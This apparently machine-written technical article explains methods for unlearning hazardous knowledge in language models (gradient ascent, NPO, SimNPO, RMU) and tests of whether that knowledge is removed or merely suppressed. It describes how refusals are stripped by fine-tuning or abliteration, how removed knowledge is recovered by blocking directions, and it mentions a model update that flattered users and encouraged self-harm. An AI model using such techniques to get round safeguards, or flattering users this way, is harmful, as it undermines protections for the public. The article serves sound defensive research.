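# Selective unlearning of harmful knowledge in language models, and how it compares with tamper detection when weights are slightly changed

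## Background: removing knowledge from a model and noticing that a model was changed

Selective unlearning edits a trained language model so that it loses chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. Tamper detection checks whether a model has lost a safeguard or differs from a version its developer vouched for. Both matter most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine a model's behaviour.

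Suppose a developer is about to publish a model's weights when the last round of testing shows that the model knows a good deal about making pathogens more dangerous. A company that sells access only through its own servers could patch the model later, but a developer cannot patch copies that others have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot recall the downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month.

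Some developers therefore test for the worst case first. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI placed below its "High" level of biological risk. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab also commits to safety testing before release, and to research on whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. The developer in the example got a worse result than OpenAI did and has to decide what to do with a finished model.

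### Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

A language model is a stack of layers. Text enters as lists of numbers, and each layer multiplies the incoming list by its weights and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed. For a simple layer with a table (matrix) of weights *W* and incoming activations *a*, the output is *Wa*.

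Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data. For each example, the training program measures how far the model's prediction is from the desired text, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. The error depends only on the reply, so nothing in the procedure pushes the model to lose the facts it would need to answer.

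There is direct evidence that the facts remain in the model. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two models with about 8 billion weights each, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked every question in open form eight or ten times, and also as multiple choice. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, and they got it right about as often on questions they had refused in open form as on questions they had never refused. The multiple-choice format was suppressing refusal. In Llama, switching off ten of the internal components that push towards an answer letter raised the probability of a reply that opens with a refusal, though only from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off randomly chosen components in the same layers barely changed it.

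Someone who has the weights can get past refusals without rephrasing the question. A short fine-tuning run can remove the refusals, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Abliteration instead edits the weights to suppress the tendency to refuse. It uses an earlier finding, which Epifantsev and colleagues also build on, that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations. Removing refusals would expose little if the model no longer had the harmful knowledge.

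### What it would mean to forget

An unlearning method changes a model's weights so that it behaves differently on one set of texts, the forget set, and as before on another, the retain set. The forget set contains texts whose influence the developer wants to remove, such as papers on enhancing viruses. The best-known method for hazardous knowledge is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles the model's activations on the forget set. Collateral damage is any loss of abilities that the edit was meant to preserve.

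Ideally, an unlearned model behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on invented facts about imaginary authors, tests for this. Because the authors do not exist, a model can have learned about them only from the benchmark's training texts. Researchers can therefore train a second model on the retain set alone and use a statistical test to try to tell it apart from the unlearned model. The forget set covers 1%, 5% or 10% of the material. None of the four methods in the original study passed at the usual threshold (a p-value above 0.05). A later survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), lists a newer method, UNLEARN, that succeeds at every size with other abilities almost intact.

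The comparison is impractical for a large commercial model because the developer would have to pay for the whole training run twice. The nearest practical equivalent is to filter dangerous texts out of the data before training begins. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls stringent filtering one of the most promising safeguards, because undoing it often takes far more computation than undoing protections added after training. In its own tests on protein models, the institute found filtering effective and selective, though not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. It is also too late for the developer in the example to filter the data, because the model has already been trained.

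The ideal concerns what a model has read, but the developer cares about what the model can do. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless training data. A model could match the ideal exactly and still piece together some of the harmful knowledge from ordinary textbooks, so a developer also has to test for the capability.

### WMDP and the role of unlearning as a baseline

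The standard test of that capability is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, introduced by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It now has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The first version had 4,157, but the maintainers removed 489 in April 2024 because they were badly formatted, too long or had too little potential for misuse, according to the Center for AI Safety's code repository for the benchmark. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. On the biology questions, a blind guesser would score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of attempts.

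A public test of weapons knowledge must not teach anyone to build weapons. Li and colleagues therefore had specialists write questions about the precursors and components of hazardous knowledge and about closely related topics, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. They held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. The two models they tested scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, though it comes from two models and one unlearning method.

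According to Li and colleagues, a low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. Using WMDP to confirm unlearning relies on the first inference, which holds only if a model that fails a question does not know the answer. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, scored 65.5% on biology in the benchmark's first version and 29.3% after an early form of Li and colleagues' unlearning edit. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%.

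Editing a finished model in this way takes little compute, whereas filtering requires training from the beginning. Li and colleagues measured the training error at a single layer and adjusted only three layers, which let them edit a model with 34 billion weights. The public evaluation collection Inspect Evals includes *WMDP*, and the test for each subject can be run with one command.

All this has made unlearning the usual baseline for newer methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a typical example, introduces a new unlearning technique, takes the forget set from WMDP's collection of papers and documents and the retain set from Wikipedia text, and reports lower WMDP scores than RMU with slightly higher MMLU scores on two models. Shared tests make such results easy to compare, but whatever the tests fail to measure also goes unchecked in every method that researchers tune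 against them.

### Removal, tamper resistance and tamper detection

A low WMDP score supports the claim that a model, as released, lacks certain knowledge. The developer relies on that claim when it decides to publish the model, and so does a business that builds a product on the unmodified model. The claim does not cover what happens once somebody changes the weights.

Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activations that its developer did not authorise. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort it takes to undo a safeguard by such a change. For fine-tuning attacks, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) define it in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* as the number of training steps before the model first reaches a level of error that counts as success for the attacker, given fixed training data and a fixed procedure.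 Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make tampering more laborious. Tamper resistance matters to the developer, who cannot recall the weights, and to the public, who would bear the harm.

Removing knowledge from a model does not by itself prevent relearning, in which an attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model so that the removed knowledge returns. Rosati and colleagues construct a case in which a model's internal signals carry no information about the target, yet a single training step restores it. How much of the knowledge can be found in a model is therefore a separate property from how quickly the model can relearn it.

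Tamper detection is for people who receive a model from someone else, such as platforms that host thousands of uploads, auditors, and users who download a copy. They want to know which model they have and what has happened to it since release. Many detectors need a trusted version, called the reference model, to compare with the suspect one. Subtracting the reference model's weights from the suspect's gives the weight difference. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this difference to find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then monitors for prompts that drive the activations unusually far along those directions. The false positive rate of such a detector is the share of harmless models or inputs that it wrongly flags.

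That rate matters because most changes to open models are legitimate. In July 2025, Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B on the hosting site Hugging Face. A detector that only checks whether the weights have changed would flag nearly all of them. Detection also helps only if somebody runs the detector. An attacker who fine-tunes a private copy has no reason to do so, and only removal and resistance can help against that person.

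The phrase "missing a small edit" can describe two unrelated failures. One is a failure of resistance, in which a small edit restores what unlearning removed. The other is a failure of measurement, in which a test does not detect that an edit was made or that it had any effect.

### A success criterion for removal that lasts

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, combine removal and resistance in one criterion and test existing methods against it. Both work at Reflection, which has a direct stake in the answer: Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, reported in October that the company had published the weights of its model Beam. Their attacker has full access to the released weights and uses fine-tuning or abliteration to bring a suppressed capability back. An edit succeeds if it meets two conditions:

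$$U(\theta_0) - U(\theta) \le \epsilon$$

$$S_f\big(r(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau \quad \text{for every attack } a \text{ within budget } B \text{ and every format } f$$

Here θ₀ denotes the original weights and θ the edited ones. The first condition limits collateral damage by requiring that *U*, which measures the skills the model should keep, drop by no more than ε. The second condition limits the target capability. An attack *a*, from the set allowed by the budget *B*, changes the edited weights, and *r* then rounds them to the number format used to run the model. This is commonly bf16, a 16-bit format coarser than the 32-bit format (fp32) used in training. The score *S* measures how well the resulting model performs the target task when the tester asks questions in format *f*, such as open-ended or multiple-choice, and it must stay at or below a threshold τ.

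The words "for every" make the criterion strict. With 20 attacks within the budget and 4 question formats, there are 80 combinations, and an edit that holds in 79 of them fails. Success is also hard to prove, because a tester can run only some of the possible attacks, and the highest score observed may lie below the true maximum. One successful recovery refutes a claim of removal, but failed attacks support the claim only for the budgets and formats tried. Proud and Fram state this limit for their own results.

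The experiments used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The factual stand-ins were 159 questions about geography, invented facts about film directors, and encyclopedic or fictional topics such as Harry Potter. The stand-in for a skill was programming in Perl, graded by running the model's programs against automatic tests. Perl is suitable because it is closely related to other languages, such as Python and Bash, that an edit should leave intact, much as dangerous virology is closely related to harmless biology. In the Perl experiments, the share of tasks solved had to fall by less than 0.10 in each of those two languages. The error in predicting ordinary text had to rise by less than 0.05 nats, which corresponds to a drop of about 5% in the probability the model gives to a typical next word or word fragment.

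The tests used public models with 67 million to 8 billion weights, most often Qwen3-8B, and no method met the whole criterion. If a method cannot cleanly remove Perl from a small model, there is little reason to trust it to remove virology from a large one. Even if a method had succeeded on Perl, the developer in the opening example would still have needed separate evidence for biology, where harmful work combines many steps and dangerous knowledge is harder to distinguish from useful knowledge.

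## How selective unlearning changes a model's weights

Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning in which the training program lowers a number, the loss, that depends on both the forget set and the retain set. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the common form as a sum of two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

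Here θ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss is small when the model behaves on the forget set as the developer wants, the retain loss is small when it still does well on the retain set, and λ sets how much the retain loss counts. The usual retain loss is the ordinary training error:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

In this formula, *x* is a prompt, *y* is the text that should follow it, and *p*θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives that text. The symbol 𝔼 means an average, here over the retain set *D*r. The error is about 0.1 when the model gives the right text a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. At each step, the program works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the total (the gradient), then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

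Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) survey work up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and find that gradient-based methods dominate because they fit existing training software and scale to billions of weights. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) sort twelve methods by whether the forget loss acts on the model's output probabilities, its activations, or its use of explicit rejections such as "I don't know". Most of these losses date from 2024 or earlier, but researchers still use them. For example, Proud and Fram used NPO, SimNPO, RMU and RepNoise in their November 2026 experiments.

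### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

The oldest approach runs training in reverse. Gradient ascent takes the ordinary training error on the forget set *D*f and flips its sign:

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Lowering this loss makes the forget text less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) reason in *Negative Preference Optimization* that training on that text made it more probable, so steps in the opposite direction should roughly undo the effect. Gradient difference adds the retain loss, which gives *L*GA + λ*L*retain.

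The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so the loss can keep falling long after the model has, in practice, stopped producing the forget text. When the model gives that text a probability of one in a million, the loss is −13.8, and at one in a trillion it is −27.6. The retain term does not fix this, because a model could hold its retain error steady and still lower the total loss indefinitely by making the forget text less and less likely.

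Gradient ascent also keeps pushing on the weights as training continues. Before a model picks its next token (a word or word fragment), it gives every candidate a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability *p*, the gradient of log *p* with respect to that token's score is 1 − *p*. Ordinary training raises *p* toward 1, so this gradient shrinks toward 0 as the model learns, whereas gradient ascent lowers *p* toward 0, so the gradient rises toward its maximum of 1 and stays near it. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps.

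Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. When the task was to forget 1% of the material, gradient ascent and gradient difference both came closest to the retrained model at the sixth training step, then deteriorated drastically. On the 5% task, gradient ascent alone soon reduced the model's general usefulness to zero, and the model wrote gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. Stopping early can avoid it, but the right time to stop varied between tasks with no pattern they could find.

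### NPO and SimNPO

Negative preference optimization (NPO) comes from a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats the forget text as the rejected answer and drops the preferred one:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}$$

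The original weights are θ₀, as before, so *r* compares the edited model's probability for the forget text with the original model's. As *r* approaches 0 the loss approaches log 1, which is 0, and it can go no lower. The positive number β controls how soon the push fades. For each example, NPO's gradient is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

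At the first step, *r* = 1 and *w* = 1, so NPO starts as gradient ascent. With β = 1, *w* falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as it was, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. Examples the model no longer reproduces therefore contribute almost nothing to the update. A smaller β delays this decline, and NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches 0. In the classifier that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the distance NPO moves the weights from their original values grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

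On the TOFU benchmark, NPO with a retain loss was the only method compared that passed the statistical test on the 10% forgetting task while keeping most of the model's usefulness. It was also the only one to pass at 20% and 30%, and with a heavier retain loss it passed at 50% and 90%.

Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that, on the 10% task, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as usefulness, though a weight of 5 made forgetting worse again. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while the NPO term changes the facts that go into them. The resulting model gives fluent wrong answers about the authors it was trained to forget, much as a model that had never read about them would.

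NPO has a blind spot that comes from measuring everything against the original model. Every example starts with the same multiplier of 1, whether the original model knew the text by heart or barely knew it. Fan, Liu and colleagues found that NPO spends too much of its effort on weakly memorised text and too little on text that the model knows well. Their alternative, SimNPO, leaves the original model out and divides by the length of the text:

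$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in the text, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and γ is a margin. With a larger γ, the push fades only at a lower probability. With β = 1 and γ = 0, text whose tokens typically have a probability of 0.9 gets about five times the push of equally long text at 0.1, starting from the first step. Fan, Liu and colleagues report better forgetting than with NPO on TOFU and on a benchmark of news articles and books.

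SimNPO's loss also cannot fall below 0, but it has no term that keeps the edited model close to the original. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with it moved far from the original as a result and lost much of their usefulness, even with a retain loss. The two reports disagree about how well SimNPO preserves other abilities, and the settings probably matter a good deal, since a higher margin strengthens forgetting but reduces usefulness. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models* still used SimNPO in August 2026 to remove individual scientific claims.

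A lower probability for particular texts is also a poor measure of lost skill. In four NPO runs on Perl by Proud and Fram, the models had lost only 8% to 15% of their original success rate at writing working Perl when their probability for correct programs fell past a preset threshold.

### RMU

RMU leaves the output probabilities alone and acts on the activations at one layer, partway through the model. Li and colleagues first draw a random list of numbers between 0 and 1, as long as the layer's activation vector, and scale it to length 1. This vector, *u*, stays fixed throughout training. Multiplying it by a constant *c* gives a target, and the forget loss measures how far the activations on forget text are from it:

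$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\big\lVert a_\theta(t) - c\,u\big\rVert^2\right]$$

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\big\lVert a_\theta(t) - a_{\theta_0}(t)\big\rVert^2\right]$$

The sums run over the tokens *t* of a text *x*, which has |*x*| tokens. The edited model's activations are *a*θ(*t*), the original model's are *a*θ₀(*t*), and the double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of squared differences between two vectors. RMU minimises *L*forget + α*L*retain, where α has the same role as λ. Both losses are sums of squares, so they cannot fall below 0, whereas the objective in gradient ascent can fall without limit. Li and colleagues chose a long target vector because their experiments suggested that later layers cannot process unusually large activations properly.

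An example with two-dimensional inputs shows how the terms interact. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a 2 × 2 weight matrix that initially leaves every input unchanged. The input is (1, 0) for a token of forget text and (0.5, 1) for a token of retain text. With *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 5, the target is (3, 4). We set α = 4, and each step moves every weight by 0.1 times its gradient.

At the start, the forget output is (1, 0) and the forget loss is 2² + 4² = 20. The retain output has not moved, so the retain loss is 0 and exerts no pull. The forget term alone makes the first change:

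$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 0\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The forget output becomes (1.4, 0.8), and the forget loss drops to 12.8. But the retain token passes through the same weights, so its output also changes, from (0.5, 1) to (0.7, 1.4), and the retain loss rises to 0.2.

At the second step both terms pull. By itself, the forget term would carry the retain output further off, to (0.86, 1.72). The retain term pushes against that drift, and the two together give:

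$$\begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 0\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1.64 & -0.16\\ 1.28 & 0.68\end{pmatrix}$$

Now the forget output is (1.64, 1.28), with a loss of about 9.2, and the retain output has moved back to (0.66, 1.32), with a loss of about 0.13. The retain term has slowed the forgetting a little and undone part of the drift. If the steps continue, both losses approach 0.

Unlearning in a real model involves far more tokens than the weights can fit exactly, so training ends in a compromise between forgetting and retaining, which is worst where forget and retain texts produce similar activations. Balancing the two can also require an α much larger than 4. In their own version of RMU, Proud and Fram set α to 2,400 for Perl and 100 for facts about film directors.

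Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. On the current version of WMDP, the final form of RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, with about the same small loss on MMLU as the early form. Yi-34B's biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7% and Mixtral-8x7B's from 74.8% to 34.0%, with MMLU losses of one or two percentage points. LLMU, an older method built on gradient ascent, did worse on Zephyr-7B. It lowered the biology score only to 59.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.1% to 44.7% and a conversation score fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

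One side effect of RMU is that the model tends to answer hazardous questions with nonsense, such as a string of blank lines. Another is that it loses related knowledge, such as introductory virology. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers for the retain set, but ordinary Wikipedia text worked better because training on text close to the forget set made the model relearn some of the forgotten material.

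Several successors to RMU keep its scheme but change the target. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), Adaptive RMU scales the target to the length of the original model's activations on the forget text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing all features of the activations alike, and proposes a more selective disturbance. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random vector with one associated with truthfulness. The models still unlearned, and they also did better on a test of truthful answers. Apparently, almost any target works if it is far enough from the original activations.

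### Rerouting, noise and imitation

Representation rerouting needs no target vector. According to Fan, Wang and colleagues, it replaces RMU's squared distance with the cosine similarity between the edited and the original activations on forget text:

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left[\frac{a_\theta(x)\cdot a_{\theta_0}(x)}{\lVert a_\theta(x)\rVert\,\lVert a_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert}\right]$$

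The fraction is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activation was (1, 0), stretching it to (5, 0) leaves the loss at 1, and turning it to (0, 1) brings the loss down to 0. The activation's length doesn't affect this loss, whereas RMU relies on it. As with RMU, the loss depends only on the texts in the forget set, so the edit may not work on a hazardous prompt that produces quite different activations.

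RepNoise (representation noising) pushes the activations on forget text towards random noise, whereas RMU pushes them all towards one fixed vector. RepNoise was hard to control in Proud and Fram's Perl experiments. In all eight runs, a single training step raised the share of lost skill from 55–64% to 76–93%.

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) changes what the model writes. The original model is given the forget text after a prefix such as "As a novice in bioweapons". The edited model is given the same text without the prefix, and the forget loss measures how much its outputs differ from the original model's. After training, the edited model should answer like a novice, or decline to answer, without being told to. But the original model produced those novice-like outputs while it still had all the knowledge, so matching them cannot show that the knowledge is gone.

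Fan, Wang and colleagues group ELM with a simpler method that trains the model to answer forget questions with "I don't know". That method's forget loss is the ordinary training error on the new answers, which makes it hard to distinguish from refusal training. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tend to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

Task arithmetic doesn't use a forget loss. In *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a copy of the base model on the forget set, subtract the base model's weights from the copy's, and then subtract this difference from the model that needs the edit. This is quick, but the difference also contains changes that the retained knowledge depends on. They therefore scale the subtraction separately for each weight, by how much the weight matters for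 the forget set compared with the retain set.

### What the objectives reward

| Method | The forget loss falls when |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference | the forget text becomes less probable, without limit |
| NPO | the forget text becomes less probable than it was in the original model |
| SimNPO | the probability per token of the forget text falls |
| RMU | activations at one layer approach a fixed vector |
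| Representation rerouting | activations turn away from their original direction |
| RepNoise | activations come to resemble random noise |
| ELM | outputs match those of the original model in the role of a novice |

All seven losses score outputs or activations on sampled text, so they don't measure whether information is absent from the weights. Two sets of weights that produce the same outputs and activations on the samples get the same score, even if one still holds facts that a different prompt or a small edit to the weights would bring out.

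In the two-number example, training approaches a matrix with rows (3, −1) and (4, −1), which sends the forget input (1, 0) exactly to the target (3, 4) and leaves the retain output unchanged. The edit is perfect by RMU's measure, but a later layer whose matrix had rows (−1, 1) and (−4, 3) would turn (3, 4) back into (1, 0), so the edit has moved the information without destroying it. If the layer had sent many different forget inputs to exactly the same vector, no later layer could have distinguished them, but any facts stored in the other layers' weights would remain.

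The retain loss, if anything, favours solutions that leave the hazardous knowledge in the weights. Knowledge of harmful and harmless biology shares many weights, and heavily altering the shared ones raises the retain loss. A narrow change that disrupts the model's internal signal only on hazardous text raises it much less. Training directly for the absence of the knowledge would require a loss that measures how hard it is to recover by any means, and nobody has a formula for that. Some methods approximate one by simulating attacks during training.

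A recent proposal at least avoids the dependence on a fixed list of forget texts. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, let the model write freely and train it to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens, while ordinary fine-tuning preserves one chosen field such as medicine. Their forget loss is the gradient ascent loss, with the model's own writing in place of the forget set:

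$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{uniform}}\big) - T\log V$$

The KL term measures how far the model's predictions are from even ones and cannot fall below 0. *T* is the number of tokens in the text, and *V* is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. This loss therefore has a floor, unlike the loss in ordinary gradient ascent. On two sets of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals), a small Llama model gave harmful answers 0.0% and 0.3% of the time after this training, compared with 21.0% and 22.9% after gradient ascent on a list of harmful examples. However, the model also forgets everything outside its field, which might be acceptable in a hospital's medical assistant but would not be in a general-purpose model. The loss also still scores only the model's output.

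### Removal or suppression

Strictly, knowledge is removed from a model only if nobody can recover it from the weights without in effect teaching it to the model again. Knowledge is suppressed if the weights still hold it but the model does not express it under ordinary conditions. Shankar and colleagues describe a level between the two, in which the edit weakens the knowledge in the model's internal representations. They use the term "true forgetting" only for a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

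Li and colleagues, who created the WMDP benchmark, state on its website that unlearning methods remove knowledge "from the model altogether", unlike safeguards that only teach a model to withhold it. To support this, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from the activations, at every layer of RMU models. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half, where they did only slightly better than chance. If RMU had only stopped the models from outputting answers that they still computed internally, the probes should have found those answers.

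Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for jailbreak text against Yi-34B. The search jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but it had produced only gibberish against the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computation. They tried just one prompt from biology and one from cybersecurity, so the result is suggestive at best.

There is also a mechanical argument that RMU removes knowledge. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from a 2024 training programme, points out that the published RMU code changes only the weights through which units inside a layer write their output. A unit that responds to hazardous text may have contributed something useful before the edit and noise after it, in which case training has overwritten the original contribution. The note's own preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

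The same note contains some of the best evidence for suppression. Its two contributors compared the activations of Zephyr-7B and its RMU version on hazardous prompts and found that the edit adds a large, nearly constant vector from the eighth layer onwards, which overwhelms the normal signal. They estimated this vector's direction separately for biology and cybersecurity, then blocked the model from writing along either direction. The model became coherent again on hazardous prompts and recovered about 71% of its lost score on WMDP biology and about 45% on WMDP cybersecurity. On Li and colleagues' figures, that would put the biology score at roughly 54%, compared with 63.7% for the original model.

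This result is stronger evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning than recovery by fine-tuning, where the new training data might have taught the model the facts again. Two directions in the activations can hardly contain the answers to thousands of questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must have still been in the weights. Finding those directions required the original model. The note attributes the unrecovered part of the score to deeper unlearning, but it could equally reflect knowledge that some other intervention would recover.

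Evidence on other methods is mixed. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar test on several of them. Blocking a direction recovered 64% of the lost biology score for NPO, while blocking randomly chosen directions recovered nothing significant. The post found no confirmed recovery for gradient difference in 16 configurations. This is some evidence that gradient difference removes knowledge, though failing to find knowledge is weaker evidence than finding it.

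NPO passes TOFU's test of resemblance to a retrained model, but the test compares outputs. Given the earlier NPO result, a model can apparently produce outputs like a retrained model's and still keep much of the knowledge, although the two results come from different tasks.

Proud and Fram found that a different question format could still recover facts that unlearning had suppressed. They used RMU on Qwen models to suppress geography facts, such as the capitals of countries. After the deepest edits, the models ranked the true completion first only 47% to 60% of the time. But when the researchers put each candidate answer in a yes-or-no question and compared the probabilities of "yes", the same models gave the true answer the highest probability for every fact tested, in all eight runs.

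Shankar and colleagues add a theoretical reason to expect gradient ascent to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Training built up the model's knowledge over a long path. A few steps of gradient ascent from the end of that path start a new one instead of retracing it, which leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

Li and colleagues were less certain in their paper than on the website. They wrote that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Replying to the research note, one of the paper's contributors wondered whether RMU should still count as an unlearning method. The contributor also explained that the paper had mainly considered a company that keeps its weights private and lets customers fine-tune the model through its servers. Such a company can apply RMU after the customer's fine-tuning, and suppressing the knowledge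 would be enough if no prompt could get past the suppression.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop anyone with a copy from blocking a direction or retraining a layer. On present evidence, most of RMU's effect on biology is suppression, and the rest is unclear. Shankar and colleagues hold that only true forgetting is a meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge, and none of the methods they reviewed reliably achieves it. A developer who applies one of these methods before release should therefore assume that much of the dangerous knowledge is still in the published weights.

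## How damage to other skills limits the removal

If a light edit leaves much of the hazardous knowledge in the weights, a heavier edit could remove more of it but would also damage wanted skills, because wanted and unwanted skills share many of the same weights.

In the progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, researchers trained a model to stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The model also unlearned "Rome" as the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. Training can make "Paris" less likely by weakening the link between France and Paris, but also by weakening the model's representation of the word "capital" or its tendency to put a noun after "is". The researchers suspect that most of the damage was to the representation of "capital", because the effect barely carried over to languages written in other alphabets.

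Many forget losses tend to cause this kind of damage because they penalise every word of the forget text. In a question about when someone was killed, only the name and the verb point to the fact, but the loss also penalises "when" and "did". In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) say this is why models collapse when unlearning runs too long. In the collapsed models they examined, no word of the question still had much influence on the answer, and the answers were nonsense.

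The damage also grows faster than the edit. Training has already brought the model close to the lowest error it can reach on ordinary text, so a very small change to the weights makes little difference to that error. For an edit of size *s* along a fixed direction in the weights, the retain loss rises by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,s^2$$

where *h* measures how sharply the error curves upwards in that direction. It is near 0 if the wanted skills do not depend on the weights in question, and large if they do. Doubling the edit roughly quadruples the damage. The formula holds only for small edits, and larger ones can fail much more abruptly.

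### Removing Perl and keeping Python and Bash

Proud and Fram measured the trade-off in their Perl experiments on Qwen3-8B. At each check, the model wrote four programs for each of 33 Perl problems, and automatic tests ran all 132. With the unedited model, 124 programs passed, a share of 0.939.

The most closely checked run used RMU to edit all 36 layers. Performance fell slowly at first, and after 367 training steps the model still solved 45.5% of the programs (60). Six steps later it solved 11.4% (15). This was one run with one random seed, but performance also fell sharply in a single step in the eight RepNoise runs described earlier.

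A likely reason for such a cliff is that one wrong token can break a program. If a program has 100 tokens and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, about 37% of its programs are entirely correct. At 98% per token, about 13% are. This arithmetic ignores the many ways to write a correct program, but it shows how a slight further drop in accuracy per token could wipe out a skill that had been declining slowly.

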